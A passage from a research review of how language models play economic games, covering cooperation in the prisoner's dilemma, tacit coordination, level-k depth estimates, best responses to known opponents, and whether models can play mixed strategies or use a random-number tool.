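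The internal rise towards cooperation also appeared in the base version of Llama-3-8B, where it reached about 0.99 and didn't fall back. Apparently this model learned to cooperate from its original training text, and later training reduced that cooperation. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in several model families when the models could see a long history of play.

#### Steering the signal

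To test whether the signal causes cooperation, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed it directly in the 8B model. They represented it as a direction, calculated as the difference between two average patterns of the model's internal activity. Adding a multiple of this direction at three layers raised the probability of cooperation from 0.39 to as high as 0.97, and subtracting it lowered the probability to below 0.01.

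Large additions also made the model's text incoherent, so they tried a narrower intervention. They set the strength of the pattern to a fixed value at one layer, and only at the last position in the prompt. As they raised this value through 20 settings, the probability of cooperation rose at every step, from 0 to 0.925, and the text stayed fluent.

This shows that a small internal change can control the choice, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a single direction for cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the calculation on three fresh sets of prompts and got directions almost unrelated to the original. Fixing these at the same high value never raised cooperation much above one half.

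Their control experiment, which applied the same intervention to three random directions, raises a further doubt. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest changed the probability of cooperation from 0.79 to 0.11 along one direction and from 0.86 to 0.04 along another. The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so the effects' inconsistent signs, which they give as one reason to dismiss the random directions, are not a good reason to do so. Effects this large along two of the three random directions suggest that intervening along many different directions can change the model's choice.

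#### The words on the actions

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt step by step without changing the structure of the game. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it, and the figures show one player's cooperation rate with immediate answers.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Without the stated equilibrium | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
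| As an unnamed task | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With payoffs rescaled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| With actions renamed Circle and Square | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Removing the sentence that gave away the equilibrium made little difference to the 8B model's play, so the model was probably not just following a hint. But it no longer defected reliably when the prompt didn't name the game, so its equilibrium play depended on recognising the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models cooperated constantly when the actions were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not when the labels were neutral.

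The researchers also generated 48 two-player games with random payoffs and neutral labels, and counted how often play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium. Qwen2.5-72B came that close in 42 per cent of the games, compared with 17 per cent for the smaller Qwen2.5-32B. In the Llama-3 family the smaller model did better, with 8 per cent for the 8B model and none for the 70B.

These games are a better test of the effect of size than the named dilemma, but there are only two models per family, and the results from the two families conflict.

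The evidence that larger models cooperate more is even weaker. Llama-3-8B is the only small model Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested, and the only model whose internal signal they changed. Bin Tareaf's results suggest that its defection isn't typical of small models. In those tests, Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in every round, and Llama-3.1-8B, a later release of almost the same model as Llama-3-8B, cooperated in 94 per cent. The two studies used different prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but small models clearly can cooperate as reliably as large ones.

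### Coordination without communication

In games with several equilibria, such as the battle of the sexes, players also have to settle on the same one. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B on such games, running each model at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

In one set of tasks, two players earn points only if they pick the same option from a list. Every match is an equilibrium, so players have to find a focal point, an option that stands out to both. Aharon and colleagues measured success as the probability that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement scores 5 when the list has five options.

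More reasoning didn't reliably improve these scores and sometimes lowered them. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first item on the list, which doesn't help when the order is random. One list contained the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People in Nottingham mostly guessed that others would choose 2000. When asked to think like someone from Nottingham and reason at length, the model often chose 1978, because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. That fact is relevant to Nottingham, but other players are less likely to think of it.

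Size had a clearer effect in the Bargaining Table, a game that combines coordination with competition. Discs worth different amounts lie on a board, and each player separately assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value; otherwise both lose 20 per cent of it. Any complete agreement, however unequal, is an equilibrium because a player who changed an assignment alone would only create a penalty.

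The models played against choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. The table shows the models' average payoffs when they were given no added instruction about strategy. The size rows average over reasoning levels, and the reasoning rows average over the two sizes.

| | Human partner | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 18.8 | 28.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 32.0 | 28.5 | 60.6 |
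| Low reasoning | 24.9 | 28.2 | 53.1 |
| Medium reasoning | 26.8 | 28.3 | 55.1 |
| High reasoning | 24.6 | 29.0 | 53.6 |

The larger model reached agreement more often, so its play was closer to equilibrium, but all the extra points went to the human partner. A player who gives up a disc that the partner also claims avoids the 20 per cent penalty, and the partner gains the disc's full value. A player who gives up a disc that the partner would have conceded loses the disc and also incurs the penalty. The larger model apparently saved about as much through the first kind of concession as it lost through the second.

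By the standard of best response, the larger model was no better, since it earned almost the same payoff as the smaller one against the same human choices. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff lowered it, from 28.5 to 25.3 for the 20B model and from 28.5 to 27.3 for the 120B model.

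## Do models respond to the opponent they face?

Playing closer to equilibrium doesn't always lead to better results, as the Bargaining Table showed. The gap between equilibrium play and the best play is wider in the guessing game that Affonso used. Players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is 0, but people new to the game average about 37, which puts the target near 25. A player who guesses 0 then loses to anyone who guessed between 1 and 49.

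A model could fail either at predicting the other players' guesses or at choosing the best reply to them, and most measures of strategic depth don't show which.

### How researchers estimate depth

On the level-k scale for this game, level 0 corresponds to a guess of 50, and levels 1, 2 and 3 correspond to guesses of 33, 22 and 15. Against real people, the level 2 guess is close to the best one and the level 3 guess is too low, so reasoning more levels ahead doesn't necessarily make a player better.

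In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects to face a mixture of all the lower levels, not just the one directly below. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution whose mean, τ, is the average number of reasoning steps in the population. If τ is 1.5, a player at level 2 expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. Their guesses would average 40, so this player guesses about 27.

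Real players also make mistakes. In the quantal response model, players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their expected payoff. The model uses the same kind of formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to gambles. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(λU), where U is its expected payoff and λ, like their β, is the player's precision. When λ is 1 and there are two actions, a player picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if its expected payoff is one point higher, and 95 per cent of the time if it is three points higher.

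### Reasoning models and chat models

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, provide an early baseline, estimating τ from 100 replies per condition from three chat models and three reasoning models. They tested the standard guessing game with 11 players, a version with two players, and a version with a target of four-thirds of the average, where the equilibrium is 100. They also used a separate two-person game in which the players have different ranges of guesses and different multipliers, and each aims for their own multiple of the other's guess.

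| Estimated τ | Standard game | Two players | Target of 4/3 | Two-person game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | – |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 7.09 | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 4.00 | 2.33 | 0 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.86 | 0 | 1.51 |
| People | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

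The reasoning models mostly scored higher. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 have no score in the last column because they nearly always failed to name the best reply in that game, even when told the other player's guess. In the 11–20 game, which Kader and Lee also ran, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned as deeply as people do.

The estimates are a poor guide to skill, though. When only two people play the guessing game, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best guess whatever the other player does. o1-preview's high score shows that it found this dominant strategy, which doesn't require predicting the other player's guess. Reversing the direction of the game brought every model's estimate close to zero. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly read about versions in which the numbers go down. The human estimates are also erratic, ranging from 0 in the standard game to 3.01 when the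 instructions left out the number of players.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, combined the two approaches. In their model, players that reason more deeply make fewer mistakes, and a separate parameter adjusts for how hard the game is. They fitted the model to the choices of 22 language models in 13 one-shot games, with 30 replies per game. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked first or joint first in seven games, DeepSeek-R1 in five and o1 in four.

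Larger models did not consistently score higher. In an earlier version of the paper by Jia and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than Llama-3.1-405B in eight of the 13 games. A Granite model with 3 billion parameters had the highest score in the basic mixed-motive game, which is similar to the prisoner's dilemma. o1's τ was 0.14 in that game and 4.74 in the basic competitive one, so τ isn't a fixed property of a model. In one game, six models have the same estimate, 4.225, probably because they chose the same action every time and reached the top of the scale.

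Asking chat models to reason step by step had no consistent effect. It raised Claude 3 Opus's result from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperation game.

Jia and colleagues also gave the models demographic personas. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus reasoned more deeply when assigned female identities, and Gemini 2.0 reasoned less deeply when assigned minority sexualities. The personas didn't change the payoffs, so a player who best-responded to the payoffs would have had no reason to play differently. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the study tested more than 30 traits on each model.

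### Different opponents, different guesses

A model may stop reasoning because it can't go further or because it expects its opponents to stop, and an estimate of its reasoning depth doesn't show which. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) therefore treated beliefs, the evaluation of actions and the final choice as separate steps. They tested eight models on a guessing game, the 11–20 game and a payoff matrix with no story or familiar name.

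The researchers first told the models how deeply an opponent reasoned, so the models didn't have to infer it. Most of the models could then work out the best response, even at considerable depth, and the reasoning models did so clearly more reliably than the others. Many of the misses in the guessing game were arithmetic errors. The researchers accepted answers within 5 per cent of the right number, and widening that margin to 10 per cent often improved the scores substantially.

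The models then formed their own beliefs, and only the description of the other players changed. The table gives each model's most common level in the standard guessing game, where "equilibrium" means the model went straight to 0.

| Model | Against people | Against language models | Against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 2 | 4 | Equilibrium |
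| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 3 | Equilibrium |
| o3-mini | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | Equilibrium | 5 |

All eight models played the equilibrium against copies of themselves, but five of them most often chose level 2 against people, a guess of about 22, which is close to the 25 that would win. This is good evidence that models respond to their opponents. It also changes how the depth estimates should be read, because a model's guess can move from 22 against people to 0 against experts without any change in its reasoning ability.

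The models' written reasoning also supports this. In a version of the game with unusual numbers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on reasoned further than its final answer required in 37 per cent of trials, and o3 did so in 21 per cent. In one trial, Claude worked out the level-4 answer and then went back to level 3, saying that most players would use one to three levels. In some replies, the models assumed that language models reason one level deeper than people because they learned from people, and then reasoned one level deeper than that.

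In these trials, the models' beliefs about their opponents came from a label such as "human" or "expert". A model could have learned from published experiments that 22 is a good guess against people, rather than working it out. The 11–20 game was harder for the models because its chain of best responses never settles on one number. Many fell back on rules of thumb, such as taking the lowest or highest number in a range. For example, o3-mini noted that every request from 15 to 20 gives the same payoff against an expert and picked 15 because it was the lowest.

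Models that mentioned equilibrium didn't always play it, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking used the word "Nash" in 177 of its 500 written answers to the 11–20 game, and in 149 of those it requested a number that an equilibrium player would never request. DeepSeek-R1 used the word in 345 answers and requested such a number in only 13 of them.

### Learning an opponent's level from past moves

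In practice, nobody tells a player how deeply the opponent reasons. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) compared models that were told this with models that had to work it out from 30 of the opponent's earlier moves.

Zhang and Sarkar first had to find suitable games, because in many games players at different levels choose the same action. For example, two players might each claim part of a pile of ten coins and get nothing if their claims total more than ten. If a naive player claims six, a level-1 player claims the remaining four, and a level-2 player claims six again. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which every level from 0 to 9 has its own action. In one of them, five players sit in a ring, and the best responses are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. A model that only subtracts three each time will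 get the fifth number wrong.

The table shows how often the models chose the action one level above the opponent's.

| Game | Told the level: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Told the level: other three models (%) | Shown 30 moves: all four models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49 | 89–91 | 81–91 |
| Ring | 41 | 71–87 | 55–66 |
| All-pay auction | 54 | 88–93 | 10–18 |
| Demand game | 49 | 84–88 | 1–3 |

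The other three models were Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the models knew the opponent's level, their actions almost always matched the beliefs they had written down. Even Sonnet's errors were consistent, with each best response in its chain correct but the chain one step too short beyond level 4. The prompts described opponents in words up to level 4 and by number after that, so Sonnet may have started counting from a different point.

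The scores for models that saw only past moves are harder to interpret. Zhang and Sarkar generated those moves with a quantal response formula, so the opponent made mistakes, but they scored models as if it made none. In the demand game, each player claims between 1 and 20. Both get their claims if the total is 20 or less. Otherwise the lower claimant gets 80 per cent of its claim and the other gets nothing. A perfect level-1 player claims 19, so they counted only 18 as correct. But at the most precise setting, which the table uses, the formula produces 19 only about 41 per cent of the time, and nearly all its other claims are lower. Against those moves, claiming 18 would earn about 5.9 on average, while claiming 15 would earn about 10.5.

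The same problem affects the modified 11–20 game, where the study counts the better reply as a mistake. Players request between 50 and 70 and receive that amount, plus a bonus of 24 if they ask for exactly two less than the opponent. Against a level-9 opponent, who should request 52, the study counts 50 as the correct answer. In 64 of 80 trials the models requested 70 instead, although they had identified the opponent almost exactly. Zhang and Sarkar treat this as falling back on the naive choice. But the formula makes this opponent request 52 only about three-quarters of the time, so requesting 50 earns about 68 on average, while requesting 70 always earns 70.

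The near-zero scores in the demand game therefore show that models didn't infer the opponent's level of reasoning from its moves, but they are little evidence of how well the models responded to those moves. The models' play against a level-0 opponent is more worrying. They described the opponent correctly but then reasoned several steps too far, when a single best response was enough.

### Disclosing the opponent's program

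The value of knowing an opponent can also be measured in points. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate new two-player betting games with hidden cards, somewhat like poker, so models can't have memorised how to play them. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 games, and the best model finished about three chips a game ahead of the worst.

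In a separate experiment, three language models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games, and the researchers ran these as programs. Other models then played against the programs, and the researchers either added the opponent's strategy to the rules or kept it hidden. On the same deals, models scored 0.72 chips a game higher when they could see the strategy (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). The score is a player's gain minus the opponent's, so the models won about 0.36 more chips per game.

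The gain was 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.45 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only GPT-5.4's was statistically significant on its own. For five games, the researchers could compute the best possible reply to each program. They scored play from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best.

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
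| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 come from lucky deals. When told the opponent's strategy, the two stronger models exploited it about as well as possible, in games they had never seen. Llama apparently couldn't use this information in these five games, but across all 20 games the data don't show that disclosing the strategy helps strong models more than weak ones.

Each match lasted a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Their lower scores against hidden strategies therefore aren't a failure to adapt. This may also explain why models that wrote more about the opponent in their reasoning didn't win more chips, while more reasoning about hidden cards or later stages of the deal went with larger wins in the games where those things mattered most. Shadarevian and colleagues did not test whether a model could work out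 an opponent's strategy over many deals.

Five frontier models also broke even on average against equilibrium opponents in 27 games that the researchers solved exactly, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a move with no expected loss in 99.1 per cent of its decisions. A predictable player can still break even in these games, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to exploit it.

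### The theorem on "reasonably reasoning" agents

A model that can best-respond to a known strategy still has to learn its opponent's strategy. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents that can do both will end up close to equilibrium without special training if they play each other for long enough.

A "reasonably reasoning" agent starts with beliefs about the strategies others might be using and updates them by Bayes' rule as it observes their play. Over time, its own play comes close to a best response to those beliefs. The theorem applies to games that repeat forever, in which players value later payoffs less than earlier ones. For any margin of error ε, almost every path the game can take reaches a round after which play stays within ε of some approximate equilibrium of the rest of the game, meaning one where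 no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

The proof has two steps. First, if an agent's beliefs never ruled out what actually happens, its forecasts of future play become accurate. Second, if its play is also nearly optimal given those forecasts, it is nearly optimal against what the others really do. When this is true of every agent, play looks like an equilibrium, though agents can still be wrong about what would have happened after moves that nobody made.

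This works even though all the players change as they learn. An opponent who learns by a fixed method still follows a single rule that maps each history of play to a next move, and the agents are learning about that rule.

Earlier theorems of this kind required exact best responses. Kang argues, partly from Ge and colleagues' gambling results, that language models don't play so precisely. He instead models an agent that samples one guess about the opponent's strategy, with probability equal to its belief in that guess, and best-responds to it. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 1 minus the sum of its squared beliefs by sampling. For example, an agent that is 90 per cent sure of one strategy and gives 10 per cent to another loses at most 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The loss shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain.

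The result for sampling agents needs several assumptions:

- **The right kind of game.** The theorem leaves out games such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where any fixed choice does worse against an opponent who best-responds to it than random play would.
- **Visible moves.** Every player sees every past action.
- **A grain of truth.** No player's beliefs give zero probability to something that can actually happen.
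- **A short list that includes the truth.** The agent considers a finite number of strategies, the opponent's real one is among them, and play eventually exposes any wrong candidate that would call for a different response.
- **Follow-through.** The agent carries out the plan it has chosen.

A language model rarely gives any move a probability of exactly zero, but that is not enough to satisfy the grain of truth assumption. Suppose an opponent always cooperates and the model keeps putting the chance of cooperation at 99 per cent. It then gives 200 cooperative moves in a row a probability of 13 per cent, and an endless run a probability of zero. To satisfy the assumption, the model has to become more and more certain of cooperation as the evidence builds up.

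### Testing the theorem's assumptions

Kang tested the theory by having copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play each other in five repeated games, 20 times each, for at least 200 rounds. One version answered directly with its reasoning turned off. A second predicted the opponent's next move and then chose its own, a method from Akata and colleagues. A third followed the sampling procedure. By rounds 190 to 200, all three versions matched some equilibrium action in every game, with one exception: the direct version failed completely in a game about selling goods of uncertain quality. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation count as success, since either can be part of an equilibrium when the game repeats.

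Kang then described one cooperative equilibrium in the prompt and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it. The sampling agents were on that path at least 99.5 per cent of the time in every game, and the other two versions never were. When the agents also had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results, the sampling agents were on it 73 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with at most 15 per cent for the others.

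These results test the procedure more than the model. The model picked the opponent's strategy from a short list supplied by the researcher. Software then simulated the possible replies and selected the one with the highest payoff. The experiment therefore built in the best response and much of the belief about the opponent. The results show that a modest model can pick a strategy from such a list, and that looking only one move ahead isn't enough to sustain cooperation. They don't show that a model would meet the theorem's conditions without this help.

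The other experiments support some of those conditions better than others. Shadarevian and colleagues found that strong models are good at finding the best response once they know an opponent's strategy. They are less reliable at choosing a plan for a long game. In Pal and colleagues' tests, three models defected almost constantly when told to maximise their points, though the game had no announced end and cooperation could have earned them more.

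There is less evidence that models learn from play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that an agent keeps the same level throughout a repeated game because it doesn't revise its beliefs about others. Kader and Lee's results are evidence against the strongest form of this hypothesis. They had groups of 11 copies of the same model play the standard guessing game for ten rounds and told them the average after each round. Every model except Gemini 1.5 was at or near 0 by the end, and the reasoning models got there sooner. But a model could do this by continuing a falling series of numbers, without forming any belief about the other players.

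The theorem also guarantees only that play will settle down eventually, not within any particular number of rounds. Most of the games in these studies last between one and twenty rounds, which may be too few.

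## Can models play mixed strategies?

Kang's result for sampling agents does not cover games such as matching pennies, whose equilibrium is a mixed strategy. To play that equilibrium, a model has to choose the right probabilities and then pick its moves at those rates, with no pattern that an opponent could learn. In November 2026, Foster reported two experiments that test these steps separately.

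### Deriving the equilibrium

The first experiment uses a lopsided version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt gave to human subjects in a 2001 study. Row wants the choices to match and Column wants them to differ. The table gives their winnings as multiples of a base prize, with Row's first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
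| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because from every cell one of the players would gain by switching. As in the 11–20 game, the actions that a player mixes must pay the same on average. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row's average payoffs are:

- Top: kq + (1 − q)
- Bottom: q + 2(1 − q)

These are equal when kq = 1, so Column must play Left with probability 1/k. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column's average payoffs are:

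- Left: p + 2(1 − p)
- Right: 2p + (1 − p)

These are equal when p = 1/2. The multiplier k doesn't appear in Column's payoffs, so Row should play Top half the time however large the prize for it is. A larger prize changes only Column's play, making Column choose Left just rarely enough that Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom. When k is 8, Column chooses Left one time in eight.

People don't play this way. When k was 8, 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's subjects in Row's position chose Top.

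### What the models chose

Foster tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones that the study calls frontier models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each model played both roles in all 12 prompt versions, with k at 2, 4 and 8 and base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000. The prompts didn't suggest randomising. The table shows play with reasoning on.

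| Model | Row: Top (%), k = 4 | Row: Top (%), k = 8 | Column: Left (%), k = 4 | Column: Left (%), k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0 | 0 |

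When k was 8, all six models chose Top about as often as people did. Top is the better choice against a Column player who picks at random, since it earns 4.5 base prizes on average and Bottom earns 1.5. But a Column player who expects Top can always play Right, which gives Column 2 and Row 1, compared with 1.5 and 1.875 in equilibrium.

Some of this play may come from memory. At the $100 prize, Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42 per cent of its Row replies when k was 4 and in 27 per cent when k was 8. The other models almost never did, so recognising the experiment can't explain why all six favoured Top.

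Reasoning didn't bring Row's play closer to equilibrium. With reasoning off and k at 8, Qwen chose Top 65.3 per cent of the time and Nemotron 55.4 per cent. Turning reasoning on raised both to nearly 100 per cent. But the answers given without reasoning weren't better thought out. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W, and as Column it played Left about half the time regardless of k.

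Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's sampling more random, doesn't solve the problem either. It moves the probability of each choice towards one half, which is right for Row but not for Column when k is above 2. At k = 8, Gemma's share of Left rose from 28.1 to 31.7 per cent as the temperature increased, further from the target of 12.5 per cent.

### Working out the mix, then picking one action

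Foster read 68 replies in full, including 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. In 45 of those 48, the model stated the equilibrium mix correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

This is less of a mistake than it seems. In equilibrium both actions have the same expected payoff, so a player who expects the opponent to play the equilibrium loses nothing by choosing either one. Randomising only protects against an opponent who can predict the choice. That can happen even in a single game between strangers, because many users can delegate to the same model. Foster points out that an opponent could learn the model's habits from one user and exploit them against the others.

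Models gave different reasons for their choices. Qwen usually chose Top because it treated Column's two actions as equally likely. Several models playing Column chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, reasoning that would lead them to choose the same action every time. In all 15 sampled replies in which Gemma or Haiku chose Left, the model broke the tie by comparing the players' joint earnings. When k is 8, the players win a total of nine base prizes at Top and Left, and three in every other cell. Breaking the tie this way isn't an error, since the prompts don't state a goal.

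Gemini made conflicting predictions in the two roles. As Row, it mostly predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would go for the large prize, so it played Right. The predictions conflict because Row does better with Bottom when Column always chooses Right. On the level-k scale, Gemini reasoned one step as Row and two as Column.

Gemma and Haiku came closest to the equilibrium as Column. Their choices varied between replies to the same prompt, so an opponent would face a real mix of moves. But the choice seems to depend on which argument the model happened to reach in each reply, not on an attempt to play Left one time in eight.

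### Why an even split doesn't prove mixing

When k is 2, neither action has an advantage, and swapping both players' actions leaves the game unchanged. Averaging over the prompt versions therefore gives one half however a model plays, so the overall shares of Top, all within about a point of 50 per cent, can't show whether the models randomised. As Row, Gemma always chose the first-listed action. Qwen did so in 1,432 of 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 of 1,440, and each of the commercial models in at least 348 of 360.

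A better test is how often two replies to the same prompt agree. If Row is playing the equilibrium, the rate is 50 per cent. With reasoning on, the models' average agreement as Row was at least 90 per cent at every value of k, except for Gemini at k = 4, where it was 57 per cent. This was the only case in which a model playing Row without help looked much like a player who was mixing.

The same problem affects broader surveys. Affonso writes that models approximate the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies. But the 25-model survey measures how often the two players' choices match over 20 rounds, and players can match half the time without randomizing, for example by alternating or following the order of the options.

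Lekeas and Stamatopoulos give a clear example in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. Their prompt for matching pennies states that the equilibrium is fifty-fifty. When the three larger models answered immediately, they came very close to those frequencies over 50 rounds, largely by alternating. In a separate run, the researchers removed the randomness from sampling, so each model always gave its most likely answer. Two copies of Llama-3-70B then alternated in step, and one of them won all 50 rounds, even though the measured distance from equilibrium was zero. The losing copy never broke the pattern, although its prompt showed that it would win by choosing differently.

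In 12 of the 48 random games the researchers generated, the only equilibrium is mixed. None of the four models played close to that equilibrium in any of those games.

### Following stated probabilities

In Foster's second experiment, the model only has to implement a given mix, with no opponent or prizes. The prompt names two letters and tells the model to choose one with a stated probability, such as 1/3, and the other the rest of the time. The nine target probabilities range from 1/100 to 99/100.

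With reasoning on, the models hardly mixed. When the target probabilities were unequal, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. A player who always chose the more likely letter, and chose each letter half the time when the probabilities were equal, would miss the targets by 15.4 percentage points on average. The six models missed by 15.5 to 18.7 points.

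Reasoning made choices more deterministic, but its effect on accuracy varied by model. Qwen's average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 points with reasoning on. Nemotron's fell from 29.8 to 18.7, because its answers without reasoning had favoured whichever letter the instruction named first, even when that letter's stated probability was 1/100.

A model might try to randomise by imagining a coin toss or a random number in its reasoning. Gemma described the outcome of an imaginary draw in about 64 per cent of its replies, yet it never chose the less likely letter. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) offer an explanation in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. A procedure for randomising doesn't help if the number it starts from isn't random. They asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 per cent of 200 replies. When they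 told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time.

GPT-4o could describe the correct distributions. When asked 200 times for one draw from a 70/30 split, it gave the more likely answer every time, but when asked to describe the results, it gave 70 and 30 per cent.

Jang and colleagues also tracked the problem through the training of OLMo-2, an open model, by measuring the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. The share was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The last stage, which is the main part of reasoning training, added the least. Most of the increase came from the two earlier stages, which are also used to train chat models.

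#### Showing a model its past choices

Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with its earlier choices in view, so that it could correct its overall frequencies. When the target was one half, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49 and 55 per cent of the time. But they switched letters between consecutive decisions 80 to 99 per cent of the time, so an opponent could have predicted most choices from the one before.

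The totals were also too regular. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while random play would do this in only about 12. When the target was 1/3, 44 of Gemma's 48 sequences contained the named letter exactly three times. When the probabilities were unequal, the commercial models and Nemotron mostly kept choosing the more likely letter, regardless of the record.

### Access to random numbers

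Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The models could choose whether to call it and how to use the result.

When the probabilities were stated, the models called the tool for nearly every decision and almost always compared its number with the stated probability correctly. This reduced average errors from 15–19 points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce at these sample sizes.

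The tool helped less in the game, where the models also had to choose the probabilities. The table's last column shows estimated exploitability as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

| Model | Used the tool when k was 4 or 8 (%) | Average error without, with tool (points) | Opponent's gain without, with tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 17.3, 2.2 | 25.8, −1.5 |
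| GPT-6 Luna | 85 | 19.5, 4.8 | 23.6, 3.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 94 | 25.2, 5.4 | 56.2, 13.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 62 | 22.2, 8.5 | 21.5, 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 17.1, 12.0 | 15.9, 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 7 | 18.5, 19.1 | 24.1, 11.1 |

Gemma used the tool in 98 per cent of its decisions when k was 2, but almost stopped using it when a larger prize gave it a reason to prefer Top. Nemotron nearly always drew a number but still played Left about 31 per cent of the time when the target was 12.5 per cent, apparently because it applied the wrong probabilities. Gemini drew a number in 287 of its 360 Column decisions at k = 4 but chose Left in only about 13, compared with about 90 at equilibrium.

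Foster concludes that Nemotron, Qwen, Gemini and Gemma remained exploitable, while the gains against Haiku and Luna could have been due to chance. The evidence that Luna was not exploitable is weak. The estimated gain against Luna was 3.7 per cent, almost the same as the 3.9 per cent against Qwen, and chance could be ruled out for Qwen because Foster collected four times as many replies from it. Luna's choices also differed significantly from equilibrium in three of the four role and prize combinations with k above 2. Only Haiku played close to equilibrium throughout.

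The original prompt didn't mention randomising, so offering the tool may also have suggested it to the models. Part of the improvement in the game could come from that hint rather than from the numbers the tool supplied.

### Deciding when to randomise

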